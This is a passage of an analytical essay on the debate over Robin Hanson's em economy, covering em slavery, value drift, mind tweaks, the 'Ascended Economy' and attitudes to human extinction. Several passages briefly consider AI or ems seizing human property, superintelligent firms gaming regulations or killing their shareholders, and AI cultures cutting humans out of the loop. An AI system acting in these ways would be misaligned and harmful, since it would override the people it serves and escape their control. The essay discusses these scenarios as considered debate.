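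In the book, Hanson inferred from the rarity of physical punishment at work today that it doesn't motivate people in advanced jobs. Caplan answered that employers avoid it because free workers would leave. His counterexample was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't leave, worked in fear of execution and built the bomb quickly. Hanson replied that Soviet and Nazi slaves weren't known for their output. Caplan agreed, but said the camps existed mainly to crush enemies, not to produce anything.

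Caplan also argued that past slave owners often used rewards as well as terror because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine slaves in ten. Copying would solve that problem. In his clearest statement of the argument, in July 2016, Caplan imagined an employer who makes a few dozen copies of a worker, gives them life-or-death incentives and records what they achieve. The employer then demands the same of every other copy under threat of horrible pain. The law wouldn't interfere, because most people wouldn't see ems as human. None of this troubled Caplan morally, since he thought ems wouldn't be conscious and would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder".

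After reading up on the economics of slavery, Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery* that slaves had usually been a minority even where slavery was common, about 10% of the population in the Roman Empire and in the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrected the second figure, writing that slaves made up at least 25% of the population in the southern states and 57% in South Carolina. Slaves can therefore become the majority where the law protects slavery and the main crop suits it.

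Hanson's stronger argument was that slavery would give employers little that an ordinary contract or a debt couldn't, because he expected most em jobs to be complex. Slave owners used close control and frequent pain for tasks such as rowing galleys, mining silver and picking cotton. Where a job needed judgement or gave slaves chances for sabotage, owners tended to allow them more discretion and let them keep some of their earnings. Hanson conceded that monitoring workers and preventing escape would get easier. He also thought that ems who fell on hard times could run more slowly and stay free, whereas the very poor in earlier societies often ended up as slaves.

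McCluskey disputed the idea that employers would know what their ems could do. A human owner who checks on a kilo-em once a day sees it about once every three years of the em's life, which McCluskey compared to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner could appoint em overseers, but McCluskey expected them to sympathise with other ems for the same reasons human managers sympathise with human staff. Caplan's test of a few dozen copies works best for uniform tasks, and its results soon become obsolete if the job changes over years of subjective time.

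A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that if a free em earns 0.1% more than its running costs, an owner who spends 0.1% on surveillance saves nothing by not paying it. At the 10% margin the owner could save more, but still not much. This limits only what an owner saves on wages, though. Caplan claimed that frightened workers would also produce more, and neither side had much evidence on that question. Hanson's research on motivation covered people who can resign, and Caplan had one striking example of skilled people who couldn't. John Hare, an Econlib reader, had once employed a prisoner on work release. He found the man less productive than he later was as a free employee, because the prisoner couldn't risk disagreeing with him.

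Hanson also argued from how the first ems would be made. Early scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would come from well-paid people at the height of their careers who agreed to give up their bodies. In Hanson's view, either these people regard ems as human and expect decent treatment, or they have been killed against their will. This makes an em economy unlikely to start with slavery, but it offers ems less protection later. Hanson admitted that attitudes might change, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill an entire slave sector, so the outcome would then depend on whether slavery was profitable.

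The five-page audit shows how much of the book depends on this dispute. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asked Caplan to judge his accuracy. Caplan replied that the whole analysis depended on which people got emulated, and that no standard academic theory covered that. Hanson counted Caplan as disputing twelve of nineteen claims, or 63%, and calculated that this would fall to 31% if Caplan dropped the assumption that ems are literally robot-like. By Hanson's grouping, two more of the disagreements came from Caplan's view that humans would own everything and ems nothing. Setting aside both groups leaves four disputed claims, or 21%. The two men differed far less about cities, firms and innovation than their overall scores suggest.

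Hanson asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who fitted Caplan's description. Hanson found that in personality studies, docility is correlated with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but more strongly with neuroticism, which hurts. Caplan thought docile slaves would be more profitable simply because owners wouldn't have to spend resources on frightening them. Hanson promised to address productivity, which he saw as the core issue, in his next post.

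By late July the argument had turned to sympathy. Hanson tried to restate Caplan's position in nine statements that Caplan would accept, and Caplan (2016) marked three correct, four partly correct and two incorrect. Caplan agreed that modern slaves would earn their owners more than they could earn as free workers, and he thought sympathy was a large part of what protects people today. He expected people to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, more like characters in a video game, and cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes flip once somebody turns out to be a machine. A reader pointed out that fiction is very weak evidence, and that other stories show people feeling guilty about hurting robots.

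Caplan wasn't worried that ems would seize human property, because he expected employers to choose ems too docile to rebel. But he calculated that if each generation of fast-living ems had only a 0.5% chance of doing so, the chance would come to about 40% per calendar year, which implies around a hundred generations a year. Hanson answered that he had offered a "reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and didn't dispute the arithmetic. The calculation assumes that every generation poses the same independent risk, though a legal order that has survived fifty generations might well be safer than a new one.

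### Whether ems deserve charity

Hanson's book also touches on whether ems would deserve charity more than people living today. In a footnote to his review, McCluskey read the passage in two ways. If Hanson meant that ems deserve help because they are poor, McCluskey disagreed, since most ems in the scenario seemed comfortable enough. But Hanson might have meant that donors could pay for more happy ems to exist, and that under simple utilitarianism this would be better than helping today's poor. McCluskey thought that version deserved "more respect and more detailed analysis", but effective altruists mostly did not discuss the question.

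At Alexander's illustrative price of $100 a year, a $1,000 donation would buy ten years of em life at full speed. A donor who prefers that to medicine for a sick child has to believe that creating a happy being is as good as helping one who already exists. She also has to believe that an em's contentment counts even if an employer selected the em for being content. Ems would also have to be conscious, which Caplan denied and Hanson deliberately did not address in his book.

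## Value drift and an economy without human purposes

Ems could be content and still care about very different things from people today. Value drift is a change over generations in what people or their successors care about, as judged by earlier generations. Hanson raised the issue in the book, writing that lives in the next era may be as different from ours as ours are from farmers' lives, or as farmers' lives were from foragers'. He accepted that readers who wanted to prevent the em future might be staying true to their core values. But he advised them to first try to see the era as its typical residents would, notice what they enjoy and take pride in, and listen to their criticisms of our time.

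Alexander, who quoted this advice on Slate Star Codex, agreed that our traditionalist ancestors would view the present with horror, but he didn't think this was a reason to relax about the future. He was infuriated by the attitude of people who notice that their ancestors would have condemned racial equality or secularism, decide that the ancestors were wrong, and approve in advance of whatever their descendants come to value. He thought such people imagine only values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalled a science fiction story set in an otherwise ordinary future of starships and alien confederations, in which rape was legal and opposing it was considered bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for speculating about it. Alexander thought the question of value drift only makes sense when the future values violate ours, and he credited Hanson with describing such a future.

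He answered by admitting that his values are provincial and arbitrary, and he defended them anyway. This is compatible with Hanson's advice to understand ems before judging them, since a reader could listen carefully to the ems, find them sincere and still prefer a different future.

### From mind tweaks to the Ascended Economy

Alexander also thought that em values would drift much further than Hanson expected. Hanson's book allows for mind tweaks, small changes to an em's simulated brain like those a psychiatric drug makes. According to McCluskey's review on Bayesian Investor, Hanson accepted that tweaks might quickly bring moderate improvements, at most a doubling of IQ. Alexander thought even small tweaks would be enough to cause large value drift, because employers who used tweaks that raised output would outcompete those who didn't. Such tweaks would also be easy to find, because researchers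 could test them on thousands of copies of one em and reload any copy that died.

Alexander began with the book's suggestion that ems might suppress their sexuality, since sex takes time and attention and they don't need it to reproduce. Hanson thought it possible that many of the most productive ems would agree to this. Alexander replied that he could already suppress sexuality with a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant, and expected it to happen "about ten minutes" into the em era.

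Stimulants such as Adderall would come next. Addiction and health risks limit their use today, but an em has no body to damage and its employer can restore it from a backup. A tweak could also imitate the drug only in the parts of the brain where it helps. Alexander feared that workers would lose both the time and the ability to let their minds drift.

Alexander's worst case was wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. Ems who controlled their own stimulation could feel wonderful without any leisure. If their bosses controlled it, ems might never want to think about anything except the task in front of them. Alexander considered this more abject than slavery. Hanson's economic case against em slavery hardly applies here, because a worker in this state would need no guards or threats.

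Alexander saw "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such ems and what he called the Ascended Economy, which keeps growing but no longer serves any human purpose. He took the idea from the philosopher Nick Land, though he warned that he might be misreading Land. To explain it, he imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a suburban mother buys a car to take her child to football practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants something else from it.

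The company then replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a program that optimises battery design and its chief executive with a superintelligent business algorithm. Each change is profitable. Later its owners are banks that lend only to increase their own value, and its customers are companies that need batteries for trucks carrying raw materials. If this happens everywhere, algorithms run banks, mines and factories that trade only with each other. They might even colonise space. Alexander called the result "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

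He still thought this future much better than we have a right to expect, though slightly worse than one with a friendly superintelligence. He thought an economy without conscious thought, or with permanently happy wireheads, might be morally neutral. Biological humans could live comfortably beside it on their investments, at least for a while, in enclaves like those of the Amish.

### Whether competition would keep ems human

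In his reply, Hanson wrote that Alexander valued leisure over work so strongly that he couldn't see people absorbed in their work as human, conscious or morally valuable. Hanson offered Alexander himself as a counterexample, because he had a demanding full-time job and still wrote long, careful essays. Hanson doubted that drugs to suppress sex and wandering thoughts would make Alexander substantially more productive, and said there would be demand in an em economy for many copies of him "pretty much just as he is".

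Hanson argued that human habits and brain modules exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so an employer who wants more work from a brain should repair and reuse these parts before throwing them out. The benefit of breaks, for example, doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated workers are. A wandering mind neglects the current task but finds hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who do only their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who manage relationships and office politics, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. Hanson added that the people we celebrate tend to be workaholics, so he didn't believe we would find no value in ems who resemble them.

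The comparison with workaholics is a good defence of ems who work long hours. It's much weaker for ems whose employers control their reward centres, because a surgeon we admire for her dedication chose surgery and could lose interest in it. Office politics is also a poor example. A worker who is good at it may win promotion without producing more, and an employer deciding whom to copy might prefer somebody who doesn't bother with it. Mind wandering is a better example, but it is little use to a spur that ends before it can act on what it notices.

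A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that an em altered to do the same work with only 10% less processing power could take over an industry, and that its designers could charge 5% of its wages as a licence fee. If an ordinary em earns $110 and costs $100 to run, which fits Hanson's guess about wages, it keeps $10. The altered em costs $90 to run and pays a fee of $5.50, so it keeps $14.50. Designers would have a strong reason to look for more such changes, which might not preserve what Alexander values.

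Hanson's reply also covers only a short period. He said he wasn't offering "any long term assurances", accepted that it was reasonable to worry about what we would lose, and claimed only that thoughtless workers wouldn't be the most productive in the early em era. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (December 2016), he described what might follow. He expected the em economy to find larger useful changes to em brains as it advanced. Most changes would still be small, and designers would mainly want changes that made ems more productive in their existing jobs and relationships, so minds, jobs and relationships would gradually change together. He thought this path would give people today more influence over the distant future than a direct jump from humans to ordinary robots.

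Alexander could accept most of this as a slower version of his own argument. Small changes that employers choose for productivity could add up to almost anything over a thousand subjective years, and Hanson didn't say at what point they would stop.

### How an economy could lose its customers

Many of Alexander's readers questioned whether an economy could stop serving people. He replied with an example in *Ascended Economy?*, a second post on Slate Star Codex. One company buys steel to make mining robots, which it sells for money or cheap steel. Another buys mining robots to produce steel, which it sells for money or cheap robots. The two could trade indefinitely and fill the universe with steel and robots that nobody wants.

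He then conceded that such a loop probably wouldn't arise except by accident. The first companies have to sell to humans, the next can sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers leads back to a person. The same seems to hold for shareholders, though he wasn't sure. A rich person could pay for a closed loop but would have no reason to. This undercuts the battery example, in which every human leaves the company but it is unclear who would still be paying for batteries. A commenter called Graeme similarly argued that even if AI left nearly everyone without work, a few million very rich people would still want things.

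But accidents do happen, and Alexander mentioned one in which two pricing algorithms pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also worried about long chains of companies, each serving the next slightly wrongly. If each of a hundred companies passed on 99% of what its customer really wanted, only about 37% would be left at the end.

He was less worried about organisations with goals of their own, such as a charity that a philanthropist programs to fund mathematics for ever, because an organisation with 0.1% of the money would have only 0.1% of the influence. But that share can grow. In an economy that doubled monthly, if the charity reinvested everything and humans spent enough that their wealth doubled only every two months, the charity would catch up with them in about 20 months. In his December essay, Hanson recommends much the same strategy to anyone who wants to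 influence the distant future, because for most of history investments have grown faster than the economy.

Human ownership wouldn't guarantee human control either. Alexander noted that companies already look for loopholes in regulations, and expected superintelligent ones to find them every time. A company whose goal was to maximise shareholder value might even kill its shareholders, because that goal doesn't require them to be alive. Regulating companies would then mean giving an AI the right goals, which he considered much harder.

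Alexander didn't expect any of this to happen, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. He described the Ascended Economy as what would follow if Hanson was right about slow AI and fast growth but wrong about human-like workers. This was a retreat from his review, where he had called such an economy "the natural end of the economic system".

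### "Disneyland without children"

McCluskey took up the worry on Bayesian Investor in July 2017. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the phrase "Disneyland without children" for a future full of agents whose existence we don't value, because they lack some important human quality. McCluskey called the quality X, since people disagree about whether it is consciousness, fun or something else. He noted that even without ems, biological evolution might remove X, though more slowly. He compared two extremes to see what would help.

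In one scenario, ems lose some trait X in a single step, which makes them cheaper to copy. If nobody can observe X, nobody will know that it has gone. If people care about X only in the abstract, they may stop caring when it becomes inconvenient, just as people who feared that cameras would steal their souls tended to drop that fear once cameras were useful. McCluskey was more concerned about losing something real but hard to measure, such as happiness. He thought farming or industry might have reduced happiness semi-permanently, and that stopping them could conceivably have been wise. This complicates Hanson's comparison with earlier eras, because people can get used to a change that made life worse.

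At the other extreme, people value a million features and lose them one at a time. Somebody gives up one feature in exchange for twice as much of the other 999,999, and then accepts the same offer again. If she starts with one unit of each of N features and their values simply add up, then after k trades she has

(N − k) × 2ᵏ

This total rises until only two features are left, so almost every trade looks like a good one. The trades are bad only if the features depend on each other, as they would if endless music had little value without anybody to share it with. When Alexander wrote that people have complicated values beyond material security, he was in effect claiming that human values depend on each other in this way. McCluskey expected incentives to push people in bad directions. His examples were letting a satellite device navigate today and letting an AI write blog posts in the future.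 By the last trade, the person would be giving up the only thing she still valued, so she would no longer have a selfish reason to do it.

Preventing these losses would take global coordination. McCluskey's best example of success was the agreement to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The results on carbon emissions and nuclear weapons were less clear. An authority policing ems might have to inspect almost any software and understand it well enough not to be misled by its owners. But he thought keeping offenders rare might be enough, since most laws aim only to keep crime at a tolerable level.

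How soon anyone would have to act depends on when X disappears. If uploading itself destroyed X, governments would have to act before ems reached 1% of the population, because ems would multiply much faster than humans. But McCluskey expected the first ems to have X, and he saw little urgency about later changes. He thought each change would make ems only slightly more efficient, which would leave the fastest ems plenty of time to react. The example of the 10% saving makes this less reassuring, because a small gain matters a great deal when ems earn barely more than their running costs.

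McCluskey was also more comfortable than Alexander with altering minds. He suspected that people dislike work largely because they evolved to focus on shorter periods than a modern career requires, and said he would gladly alter his own mind to fix this.

### Hanson's score for human extinction

Caplan asked Hanson how much the survival of biological humans mattered to him. At Econlib (2016), he asked Hanson to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it is, the em era as Hanson describes it, and the em era if it ends in human extinction within a calendar year.

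Hanson took Caplan to be asking about the value of the entire future, and answered on a different scale, from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans never develop any AI and eventually die out naturally, and a 5 to one that reaches the em stage with a decent chance of continuing further. Because these scores rate entire futures, they don't measure the quality of life on Earth today or how pleasant an em's life would be. If biological humans went extinct a year after the em stage was reached, the score fell to 4.9, a drop one-thirtieth the size of the 3-point gain from reaching that stage.

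In a follow-up at Econlib (2016), Caplan accused Hanson of treating human extinction as a minor downside of progress. Caplan thought it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, no matter how many ems existed, and was sure Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew. Hanson replied in the comments that losing 0.1 of the future's total value is "a HUGE harm" if that total is huge. He said Caplan's horror made sense only to people who believed that minds must be made of particular atoms to matter.

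A small fraction of an enormous total can be enormous, so the score doesn't show that Hanson was indifferent to extinction. But 4.9 makes sense only if ems and their successors have lives worth valuing. Caplan thought ems would feel nothing, and Alexander feared that competition would remove whatever made them valuable. Hanson didn't explain how he chose the 5, so it's unclear how much he allowed for either possibility.

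### Later views on drift

Alexander's view had changed little by 2024, when he made his 2016 objection more specific in *Should The Future Be Human?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. He was more willing to accept AIs as humanity's successors if they were conscious and clearly separate individuals, and he discussed whether they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He still worried that competition might not preserve consciousness, since only a few of the useful ways of processing information might involve it.

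Hanson has become much more worried about drift, though of a different kind. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a LessWrong post, summarises a 2024 talk in which he said he was "scared". He argued that competition between cultures does more to keep them adaptive than change within each one. He said that the number of cultures has fallen sharply over the last couple of centuries, and that famine and war now eliminate fewer of them. Cultures keep changing, but harmful changes are less likely to be weeded out. He returned to the subject in *Cultural Drift* (2026), a short talk in Puerto Rico.

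In 2016 Hanson urged people who wanted to defend their era's values to listen to ems first. On Overcoming Bias he has since described his "key ask" as saving cherished parts of our culture before successor civilisations discard them. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* suggested that people who want to preserve truth-seeking through a dark age could do so more simply by building monasteries, as earlier societies did.

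Hanson hasn't become more sympathetic to fears about AI values, however. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that training an AI reveals little about what it will want once it is powerful, and that it will probably kill us and itself contain little of value. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replied that this reasoning would apply equally to any descendants changed by training or natural selection, including human ones. He added that human culture also changes quickly and makes people's desires very pliable. This is a fair objection to anyone who fears change as such, but it doesn't show that an AI's values would stay as close to ours as those of human descendants, who would start with brains much like ours.

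Hanson's proposed remedy for cultural drift is close to what Alexander feared. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson wrote that he was a little more optimistic if human-level AI or ems arrived before our civilisation fell. People resist letting capitalism control more of human life, he argued, but might let it control the world of AIs, where competition could select cultures strongly enough to end the drift. He thought people might prevent this by giving AIs too many protections or forcing them to follow human culture. A reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be "to cut us out of the loop altogether".
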